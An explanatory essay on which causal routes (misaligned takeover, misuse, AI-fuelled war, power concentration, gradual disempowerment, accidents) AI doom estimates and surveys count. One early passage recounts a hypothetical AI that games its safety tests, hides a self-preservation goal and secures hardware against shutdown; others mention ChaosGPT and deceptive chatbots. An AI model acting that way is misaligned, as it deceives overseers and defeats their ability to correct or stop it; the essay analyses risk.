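# Which causal routes count toward an AI doom figure

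## What is an AI doom figure, and by what routes could the catastrophe come?

An AI doom figure is the probability that a person or group gives to AI leading to an extreme catastrophe for humanity, such as extinction. Researchers and journalists usually call it p(doom). The number alone does not show which events it covers. One blogger gives a p(doom) of 2.6% for misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) killing or disempowering everyone. The same blogger gives a separate probability of about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Without that explanation, "my p(doom)" could mean either number or their sum of nearly 11%. An estimate is narrow if it counts only a takeover by misaligned AI, and broad if it counts several or all of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

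Both kinds of doom figure are degrees of belief rather than measurements. They express how strongly someone expects the event, given what that person knows and how they weigh it. A person at 10% expects it about as much as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from the records of many drivers, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 explainer, describes p(doom) as a "best guess" and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

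The blogger reached 2.6% by multiplying five guesses: that someone builds superintelligent agents (90%), that ordinary training fails to align them (30%), that more deliberate alignment work fails too (30%), that no near miss leads people to shut the AI down (40%), and that the AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone (80%). Each guess assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Readers can dispute each step, which they can't do with a gut feeling, but every factor is still a judgement, and the decimal place comes from the arithmetic. The calculation also leaves out terrorism and war, and refining the five factors would not add them.

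### Outcome and route

"Doom" is vague about both the outcome, which is the condition humanity ends up in, and the causal route, which is the chain of events by which AI leads there.

Axios found that some people mean literal extinction by doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The wider term is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023) explains why the term extends beyond extinction in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a philosopher's survey of possible definitions. A war or pandemic might leave survivors at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian regime might use technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Humanity would survive in either case, but the loss could be similar in size to that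 from extinction. Greaves therefore explores definitions that include any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

Unless the definition refers to expected losses, an observer just after a global dictatorship took power could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had occurred, because they could not be certain that the dictatorship was permanent. Greaves does not count the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as a catastrophe in itself, because the loss might be small if our successors, possibly artificial ones, were also intelligent and sentient. So two people could expect the same events and still report different doom figures.

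### The routes

Misaligned takeover, the route most closely tied to the word "doom", happens when AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control of the world against human wishes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe a hypothetical case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. A company trains a system that comes to understand that it is in training. The system learns to behave as its testers want and passes every safety test, while keeping a goal of self-preservation that the tests never reveal. The company releases it, and users come to trust it until shutting it down would be very disruptive. The system then secures some of its hardware against being switched off and pursues its own goals, and people notice too late. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts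 contributed, such a loss of control would require AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity.

In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had such a motive in 1995, when it attacked the Tokyo subway in the hope of bringing about the end of the world and killed 13 people. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could supply the competence that such groups lack. In their hypothetical scenario, a biotechnology company's AI model leaks onto the internet, and an extremist group uses it to engineer a lethal virus after years of failed attempts. The virus spreads unnoticed for months and kills millions. That falls well short of extinction, so the scenario would need a further step to count toward a doom figure, such as a pathogen that reaches almost everyone or a society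 that never recovers.

An AI-fuelled war is a war between humans that AI makes more likely or more destructive. In one version, military leaders let AI systems retaliate on their own because they fear reacting too slowly to a surprise attack. One system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes, the other side's systems respond, and the exchange is over before anyone has worked out how it began. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a version in which AI need not take part in the fighting. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to hit back after a first strike. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the other would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost those weapons. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system misbehaved and no one misused one.

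In the power concentration route, the AI obeys its owners, a person or small group who use it to gain lasting, unchecked power. Dictators have so far needed large numbers of people to watch and coerce the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, an ever smaller group could rule without them, and that the regime might also survive the death of its leader, when many earlier regimes fell. The process could start with a justified measure. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, considers a state that introduces surveillance it needs to stop rogue actors with dangerous AI, then extends it to other purposes.

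In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without a coup or a single culprit. People let AI handle their emails, then firms let it run whole departments, because rivals that do so are cheaper and faster. Business speeds up until humans can no longer follow it, which gives them another reason to hand over more. They also lose the skills they no longer use. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "a gradual slide into dependence". Their scenario ends close to a takeover, with AI systems that pursue their goals without regard for human wellbeing and that nobody can switch off. But they hold that a wholly dependent humanity has already lost effective control before any system acts against it.

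Besides these five routes, a catastrophe might happen by accident, without any human or AI intending it. Such accidents happen in well-run institutions. Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while cleaning up code, and a model meant to write uplifting text learned overnight to write hateful and obscene text. In 1979, poor maintenance and a procedural failure at a Soviet military laboratory released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. With stronger AI, a laboratory might train a dangerous system to study it and then lose a copy. The outcome would depend on who or what used the copy, which suggests that an accident will often start another route, as when a leaked model leads to misuse or a false alarm leads to war. The clearest exception is the breakdown of automated infrastructure that everyone depends on. Martin imagines a computer virus that spreads through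 interlinked AI systems in banking, healthcare and defence and leaves tens of millions of people without access to their money. Even in this scenario, hackers start the attack, though they intend to hit a much smaller target.

The entries below pair routes with outcomes and show how little either determines the other. They are examples of what could happen, not estimates of how likely each is.

| Route | Extinction | Collapse without recovery | Survival, with control lost for good |
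|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | AI systems kill the people who could interfere with them | A long struggle over power plants and data centres ruins both sides | AI systems run the world and leave humans alive |
| Misuse | An engineered pathogen leaves no survivors | Scattered survivors never rebuild | An extremist releases an AI agent with orders to dominate the world, and it succeeds |
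| AI-fuelled war | New weapons kill everyone | Survivors live at subsistence level | The victor rules everyone permanently |
| Power concentration | Only indirectly, for instance if a revolt becomes an all-out war | A regime that nobody can correct ruins what it rules | A regime with automated police and soldiers never falls |
| Gradual disempowerment | An AI-run economy takes the land and energy that people live on | The automated systems fail and nobody can do without them | People live in comfort and decide nothing |

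"I mean extinction" therefore leaves the route open, and "I mean takeover" leaves open whether a world of living but powerless humans counts.

### How researchers have divided the field

Published classifications do not follow these five routes, and they differ from one another. In 2019 most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories look only at the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which asks how technology changes the situation in which people decide. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask why an avalanche's slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers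 had turned off its emergency brake, under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident if judged by its last step, but it also had structural causes, so "structure" is less a third category of events than a second way of looking at the same ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues give structural causes their own category. Their four sources of risk, with the type of cause in brackets, are malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Bengio and colleagues use three categories, which they describe as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. These are malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that come from widespread deployment. None of the eight subsections under those headings is about war or power concentration, partly because the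 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

| Route | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Accident | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions (loss of control) |
| Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| AI-fuelled war | Structure | AI race | No heading |
| Power concentration | Misuse or structure | Malicious use | No heading |
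| Gradual disempowerment | Structure | AI race | Systemic risks, in part |
| Unintended accidents | Accident | Organisational risks | Malfunctions (reliability) |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not discuss takeover or gradual disempowerment by name, so some cells in their column are inferred from their definitions. Bengio and colleagues are marked "in part" because their section on loss of control covers only active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. They distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control as they come to rely heavily on AI. They briefly discuss something similar to the passive kind under risks to human autonomy.

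Different schemes can put the same event in different categories. Suppose someone deliberately builds an AI agent to escape human control, and it does. Hendrycks and colleagues class this as malicious use. They cite ChaosGPT, a 2023 project in which someone instructed an agent based on GPT-4 to "destroy humanity". The agent did no more than some research on nuclear weapons and post a few tweets. Bengio and colleagues class the same possibility as loss of control, which they count as a malfunction, although the system would be doing what its builder wanted.

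Negligence is also hard to classify. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended catastrophes somewhere between accident and misuse, and reads the post as allowing that they might make up most of the risk. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, sees less of a gap between negligence and accident, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

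The meaning of "misuse" varies more than that of the other terms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe associate its clearest cases with malicious motives. Martin applies it to every existential catastrophe that results from human decisions about AI rather than a takeover by the AI itself, including war, totalitarianism and an unwanted, slow decay of institutions. So someone who adds "misuse" to a narrow doom figure may be adding one route or nearly all of them.

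## Which routes do well-known estimates include?

Few of the best-known doom figures come with a statement of the routes they cover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked his out premise by premise and wrote down what he had left out. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, put his in a table in *The Precipice* (2020) and explained it in an interview that year, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They describe how on the book's website, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*

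Other figures began as a remark or a post. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one on stage in September 2025, as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, posted his on X a year later, and Shendruk quotes the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). Most readers see Geoffrey Hinton's and Elon Musk's figures in press lists, which seldom include the question they were answering.

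| Speaker | Figure | Date | Stated routes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | About 5%, later over 10%, by 2070 | April 2021, May 2022 | Misaligned AI that seeks power; leaves out AI that empowers the wrong people | Carlsmith |
| Ord | About 10% in the next 100 years | 2020 | Loss of control to AI more intelligent than humanity; may or may not include a slow slide and misuse | 80,000 Hours |
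| Yudkowsky and Soares | No percentage in the book's thesis | 2025 | Superhuman AI uses up the Earth's resources for its own ends | If Anyone Builds It |
| Amodei | 10–25% | 2023 | None in the press lists | Axios |
| Amodei | 25% | September 2025 | None | Axios |
| Hubinger | Over 10% within a decade | September 2026 | None beyond "AI could kill all humans" | Shendruk |
| Hinton | 10–20% | In press lists of September 2026 | None in the press lists | Axios |
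| Musk | Around 20% | In press lists of September 2026 | None in the press lists | Axios |

### Narrow figures

Carlsmith estimates how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 through one route. The route involves systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict how gaining power over humans would affect those plans. He splits the route into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

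| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
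| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is just over 5%. The premise about deployed systems limits the causal routes most, because it requires the AI to seek power in ways its designers did not intend, owing to a problem with its objectives. If a dictator orders an AI to crush all opposition and it does, the case fails the premise because the dictator intended the result. The premise also excludes cases where an extremist gets an obedient AI to design a virus, or generals fight a war with obedient weapons. In a footnote, Carlsmith confirms that he leaves out scenarios in which "AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways".

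The same footnote leaves out misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI running an electrical grid that should supply two towns. A flaw in the AI's objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This misaligned behaviour could do serious harm, but he considers it much less dangerous because the system isn't hacking into other computers or resisting correction.

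Carlsmith's category still covers more than a sudden coup by a single machine. Many systems of similar ability could compete with one another and leave humans with no say. They could also gain much of their power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. The figure therefore includes some cases that look like gradual disempowerment, provided that AI systems actively seek the power that humans lose. It excludes cases where people hand over one decision after another to systems that never sought power. He also excludes a handover that humanity chooses deliberately and with full understanding, which he thinks might be right.

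Carlsmith also counts catastrophes caused by recklessness. If a firm releases a system that it thinks will probably seek power, he calls the result unintended, though he admits that this classification "isn't particularly principled". He would count a catastrophe whether the power-seeking AI used nuclear or biological weapons, or backed a dictator or a terrorist group for its own purposes. Knowing only that a pandemic had ended civilisation would therefore not be enough to tell whether it belonged in his 5%.

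Carlsmith leaves out so much partly because he set out to examine one argument, and partly because of where he thinks the danger lies. He says there are other ways to worry about AI, including other ways it could cause an existential catastrophe. Andrew Critch, another researcher, argues that the focus should be on a world with many people and many AI systems, where trouble can arise even if each system serves its own designers. Carlsmith disagrees, and writes that he would feel substantially better if people could get AI to do what its designers intend.

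In May 2022 he raised his estimate of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 to over 10%, because he had become more worried about the same route. Even for this one route, multiplying his low and high guesses for the six premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He would also add a percentage point or two to the original 5% for power-seeking cases that don't fit every premise, such as a system that someone builds out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, but he adds nothing for misuse or war.

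It is harder to tell which routes Ord's figure includes. In *The Precipice*, he puts the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 10. His table has separate entries for engineered pandemics (about 1 in 30), nuclear war (about 1 in 1,000) and a group of other human-made risks that includes dystopian scenarios (about 1 in 50). His total for all risks is about 1 in 6.

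These entries mostly follow the kind of disaster, and AI could contribute to several of them. A virus that extremists designed with AI would presumably go under engineered pandemics, a nuclear exchange that AI made likelier under nuclear war, and a permanent dictatorship that relied on AI under dystopian scenarios. If Ord sorted them this way, the 1 in 10 leaves out part of AI's contribution to his total. Moving those cases to the AI entry would raise his AI doom figure and leave the 1 in 6 as it was. (Ord has a separate concept, the risk factor, for things that raise other risks without being catastrophes themselves.)

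A reader of the book raised this ambiguity soon after it came out. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, lists five things that "unaligned AI" might cover:

- AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want
- AI that is trying, but makes catastrophic mistakes
- AI that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator
- AI that follows the values people believe they have, when these differ from what they truly value
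- AI that destabilises something like nuclear strategy as a by-product of its normal use

Ord mostly discusses AI that seizes control, which he calls the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions "other threats", including "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" and the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful systems. MichaelA could not tell whether the 1 in 10 included these, whether Ord thought them negligible, or whether they were an additional risk that the table left out. Ord seems unlikely to have thought them negligible, since his table lists a risk of one in a billion. MichaelA's tentative view was that at least the first four items on the list could each matter, and that none outweighed the other three combined. On that view, a figure that covered only one of them would leave out much of the risk.

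Ord told 80,000 Hours that the 10% came from two guesses: a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, and a 20% chance that it then fails to stay in charge of its future. He based the 20% largely on how hard alignment researchers find their own problem. This reasoning is about AI taking control from humans. Gradual disempowerment could fit, because humans lose control there too. A dictator with an obedient AI fits much less well, because a human would still be in charge, and an engineered pandemic doesn't fit at all. So Ord's 10% is probably a figure for misaligned takeover, perhaps with some gradual disempowerment included. He warns that each entry in the table could easily be three times too high or too low.

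Yudkowsky and Soares are clearer about the route. They think that if people rush into creating smarter-than-human AI, the most likely outcome is that it "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end" and wipes out humanity in the process. They say the book's title does not express complete certainty, and compare it to what someone might say on seeing a friend lift a vial of poison.

Their claim is conditional, however. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a defence of the book against a critical review, gives the thesis as "if anyone builds ASI with modern methods, everyone will die" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The post also denies that the book argues for any particular level of confidence, such as 90%. To get a doom figure from the thesis, a reader also has to estimate how likely anyone is to build ASI. Someone who was 95% sure of the thesis but saw a 30% chance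 that a treaty would prevent ASI would arrive at about 67% for this route.

The condition also affects the other routes. "Anyone" includes careful companies, dictators and terrorists. If none of them can control a superintelligence, a dictator who builds one to rule the world will die with everyone else, and power concentration hardly arises at that level of AI. Weaker systems might still help someone start a pandemic or a war, but the thesis isn't about weaker systems. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Most of the misuse and war that a broad figure adds would happen before superhuman AI.

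### Amodei's 25%

According to Windows Central, the interviewer at the September 2025 event asked Amodei how likely it was that AI would end in disaster, and he replied, "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly." Neither the question nor the answer mentions a route. "Really, really badly" could describe the result of any of the five routes, as well as some outcomes that nobody would call existential. In its article on the remark, Axios also mentioned chatbots that resort to deception, Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs, and data suggesting that AI could widen existing inequalities.

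There is one hint that Amodei meant the number broadly. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* also quotes him on the "75% chance that things go really, really well". The two chances add up to 100%, and an AI-fuelled nuclear war would not count as things going really well, so it would have to fall within the 25%. A remark from a conference stage is weak evidence, though, and taken literally this one leaves no room for a middling future. TechRadar interprets "really, really badly" as including "badly misused AI" and runaway outcomes, but Amodei didn't say that.

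Amodei's worries are much better documented than his estimate. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes at length, aims to "map out the risks that we are about to face". On terrorism, he writes that biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about", and he thinks there is a real danger of an attack with millions of casualties. He also writes that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies him, and he calls AI companies, his own industry, "the next tier of risk" because they could, for example, use their products to brainwash an enormous user base. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, points out that little of this was new. Amodei had warned for years about biological and chemical weapons, AI that escapes human control, job losses, and the concentration of power and wealth.

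His fears therefore include takeover, misuse and power concentration. Job loss is not a route to existential catastrophe on its own, though it could be a step in gradual disempowerment. But a list of his fears does not show which routes he counted in the 25% he gave four months earlier. Someone can be very worried about an attack that kills millions and still leave it out of a doom figure, because humanity would recover. The broad reading of the 25% is more likely, but it is still an inference.

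Press lists also include an older Amodei figure, 10–25% from 2023, but describe it differently. Axios calls it the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which readers could take to include any route. Shendruk lists it in a table of p(doom) values after explaining that people use the term for the likelihood that AI gets out of control and kills everyone, so readers of that table would take it to cover only that outcome.

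### Figures without a route

Hubinger wrote in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put his own probability at over 10% within the next decade. He gives a specific outcome, extinction, and a deadline, which is more than most doom figures include, but he doesn't say by what route AI would cause it.

The context suggests that Hubinger meant misaligned takeover. He works on alignment, and he was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His wording supports this reading too, since AI does the killing in his sentence. But people also say that cars kill thousands every year, and if an extremist used AI to design a virus that left no survivors,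 many people would say that AI had killed everyone. Anyone who cites the 10% as a takeover estimate is probably right about what Hubinger meant, but is adding something he didn't write.

In the same week, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, named a route without giving a probability, though he had published probabilities on other occasions. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Axios also reports that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if it builds one without more robust alignment, and that he thinks "most people could die" as a result. His statement is vaguer than Hubinger's about how likely the catastrophe is, but it is clearly about losing control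 of AI rather than about terrorists.

Axios describes Hinton's 10–20% as the chance that AI "causes human extinction". *The problem with P(doom)*, an October column by Harford (2026), reports a recent BBC interview in which Hinton thought 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Neither version specifies how the extinction would come about. In an ordinary sense of "causes", AI would also cause human extinction if it led two nuclear powers into a war that neither had wanted and that killed everyone.

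Reports differ even on Musk's number. One Axios article gives his estimate as around 20%, another as "as high as 20%", and Shendruk gives 10–30%. The first is a central estimate and the second is an upper limit, which the top of Shendruk's range exceeds. None of the three sources links the figure to a causal route.

Even careful writers tend to define the outcome but not the routes that lead to it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean the risk of extinction from AI rather than extinction in general, and "the probability of x-risk" to mean the probability of "extinction by AI". These definitions exclude asteroids and catastrophes with survivors, but they don't settle whether extinction comes "by AI" when a person asks an AI for a pathogen and then releases it.

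### Numbers side by side

Hubinger's and Coxon's posts prompted a wave of articles that collected doom figures. Axios, in its explainer from that month, usefully separates two broad paths that worry experts: people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. But it doesn't connect either path to the figures it lists, which are 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Musk, 10–25% for Amodei and 10–20% for Hinton. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathers nine experts under a headline in which all of them warn that AI "could kill us all very soon".

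The effect is strongest where the numbers are close together. Axios calls doom "a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe", yet it cites Hinton's 10–20%, Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25% as evidence that influential figures had echoed Hubinger's position for years. The similar figures make them appear to agree, although Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years and Amodei about things going really badly, with no date in the quoted answer. Two people could both say 20% but disagree about the likely causes, if one fears only takeover and the other fears mainly engineered pandemics and dictators.

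Wide gaps between estimates can mislead too. Shendruk lists OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman at above 0%, Amodei at 10–25%, Musk at 10–30%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at above 80%, and Yudkowsky at above 95%. Shendruk regards these figures as hunches expressed as percentages, and is not surprised that made-up numbers are "all over the place". That is fair, but some of the spread could arise even among people who agreed completely, if some reported only the risk of takeover and others added the remaining routes. Differences in scope can't plausibly explain the whole gap between Altman and Yudkowsky, but nobody can say how much they explain unless the estimates specify which routes they include.

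Shendruk's single definition, AI that gets out of control and kills everyone, fits Yudkowsky. It less clearly fits Hendrycks, whose overview of catastrophic risks treats malicious use and an AI race as separate categories from rogue AI. Shendruk also changes Hubinger's time frame, quoting "within the next decade" correctly but then restating it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

Harford describes a large mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, without thinking seriously about what form that power would take. Even if their forecast was perfectly accurate, they could not use it to predict whether customers would want mainframes or laptops and game consoles. A doom figure that doesn't specify a route has a similar gap. If 20% is right, it still matters whether most of that risk comes from a system that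 deceives its makers or from a laboratory that sells DNA to someone making a bioweapon.

Speakers sometimes reveal by accident which routes they count. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts that AI will end in disaster, told an interviewer that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", a remark that Axios lists alongside percentage estimates. The comparison works only if nuclear war is separate from AI doom. A doom figure that counts wars AI makes more likely would already include part of the nuclear risk.

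## How do surveys and forecasting questions decide what counts as caused by AI?

Surveys and forecasting projects have to write their questions down, so readers can check the causal clause, meaning the words that link AI to the outcome. These clauses differ a good deal, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a terrorist group asks an AI model to design a weapon, the model does so, and the group uses the weapon to kill most people. Assume that enough people die to meet each question's definition of the outcome, so that only the causal clause matters.

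Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance in 2020. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed a similar group in 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and a smaller follow-up in 2023. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the follow-up. The organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The public forecasting site Metaculus hosts the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) and a later question by the user lbiii (2024).

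| Survey or question | What links AI to the outcome | Does the terrorist attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | People could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently | Yes, as misuse |
| Bensinger, on research | Humanity did too little technical AI safety research | Yes, if research could have made the model refuse |
| Bensinger, on intentions | AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | Probably not |
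| The 2022 tournament | AI is the direct or proximate cause | Yes, if AI's part was substantial and recent |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | It would not have happened without AI developed after 2022 | Yes, if over 80% of a panel agrees |
| Grace and colleagues, on advances | "Future AI advances" cause it | Probably |
| Grace and colleagues, on control | "Human inability to control" AI systems causes it | Unclear |
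| Metaculus, 2019 series | An "artificial intelligence failure-mode" | Probably not |
| lbiii | AI will "cause" it | Probably |

### Dividing the risk by route

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett made the most direct attempt to find out which routes researchers have in mind. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 answered. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Their answers therefore show each scenario's share of the risk, not how large the risk is.

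- Superintelligence: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Influence-seeking AI: training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humans die out or lose all influence once the systems are capable enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
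- War: a war between humans, made worse by developments in AI, causes the catastrophe.
- Misuse: one or more people or groups cause it by intentionally misusing AI.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had the highest median, at 20%. The median total for the three misalignment scenarios (superintelligence, influence-seeking AI and easy-to-measure goals) was 50%. This total can exceed the sum of the three medians, which is at most 37.5%, because someone who gives 70% to one scenario has a high total but hardly moves the median of any scenario. Means do add up, and the mean for each scenario was between 15% and 18%, so the means for the three also total about half.

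Respondents put roughly half of the risk outside the scenarios that dominated discussion at the time. Some of these "other" scenarios may also have involved misaligned AI, so that half shouldn't all be assigned to war and misuse. Most of the ones respondents described in comments had no public write-up. The half assigned to the dominant scenarios doesn't measure only misaligned takeover either, because the scenario with easy-to-measure goals looks more like gradual disempowerment.

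Respondents also disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. For superintelligence, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or below and a quarter 20% or above. Their confidence in their answers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair die). Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario, possibly because they had come to expect another scenario to happen first.

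The survey has unusually explicit rules for human acts. A catastrophe counted under war only if it would not have occurred without developments in AI and its proximate cause, the last decisive act before the harm, was something people did deliberately, such as firing nuclear weapons. A catastrophe could therefore count as caused by AI even if no AI system took part in the fighting. To avoid double counting, the misuse scenario excluded misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI. The invented terrorist attack counts as misuse unless the group strikes during a war that AI brought about, in which case it counts under war.

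Some cases still fit both descriptions. Suppose that two states would have gone to war anyway, and one of them uses an AI-designed weapon that turns the war into an existential catastrophe. This case fits the war category, because the catastrophe would not have happened without AI. It also fits the misuse category, which excludes only wars that AI brought about. Such a case is plausible, since states already at war have strong reasons to try new weapons, but respondents had to decide for themselves where to put it.

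### What would have happened otherwise?

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett defined an existential catastrophe "due to AI" before dividing up the risk. Their definition covers any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, whether AI causes it directly or is a risk factor without which it would not have happened. It also covers a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

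This definition compares the actual world with one where people handled AI better, not with a world without AI. Taken literally, it includes a natural pandemic that AI did not help start, if better AI would have produced a vaccine in time. It also includes the terrorist attack if better-governed AI would have stopped the group, even if they could have designed the weapon unaided. Respondents may not have read it so literally. Their median probability for such a catastrophe was 10%, and 5% for one within the next 50 years.

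In the 2022 tournament, FRI asked 80 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) and 89 experts for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. According to *Conditional Trees*, a later FRI report (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), AI had to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. That included events that would not have occurred, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" substantial AI involvement within the preceding year.

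In the terrorist case, most people would call the group's decision to release the weapon the proximate cause. The tournament's rule can still attribute the attack to AI, because it also accepts a but-for cause, something without which the event would not have happened. But the rule has a one-year window. If the group uses AI to design the weapon in March and releases it in October, the attack counts. If the group hides the finished weapon for three years, the attack probably doesn't count unless the group also relied on AI to carry it out, even though AI did the same design work in both cases.

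The forecasters' written arguments suggest that they imagined different routes. On a smaller catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, one team argued that armed forces might adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it, making nuclear war more likely. On extinction, several teams asked why an AI would bother to hunt down people on remote islands or in jungle villages. That is a good question about misaligned takeover, but it matters less if terrorists have released a pathogen, because that route doesn't depend on the AI's goals.

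In a survey after the tournament, FRI left out the causal clause. It told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as much) had arisen by 2070, then asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI in their tournament forecasts. Among domain experts it was 6%, compared with 2%. A published comparison labels both sets of numbers "AI extinction risk" and presents the rise as a result of assuming advanced AI. Some of the rise could instead come from the later question's broader scope, which included extinction from asteroids, natural pandemics and wars in which AI had no role.

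For the 2023 follow-up, FRI brought together eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk and eleven who were concerned about it. Rosenberg and colleagues defined "AI causes" to mean that more than 80% of a panel would believe the catastrophe depended on developments in AI after 2022. The definition no longer mentioned proximate cause or set a one-year limit. The panel would consist of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, half working on global health and wellbeing and half on long-run risks to humanity. Nobody could convene the panel after an extinction, so the forecasters had to predict what such people would conclude if they knew the facts.

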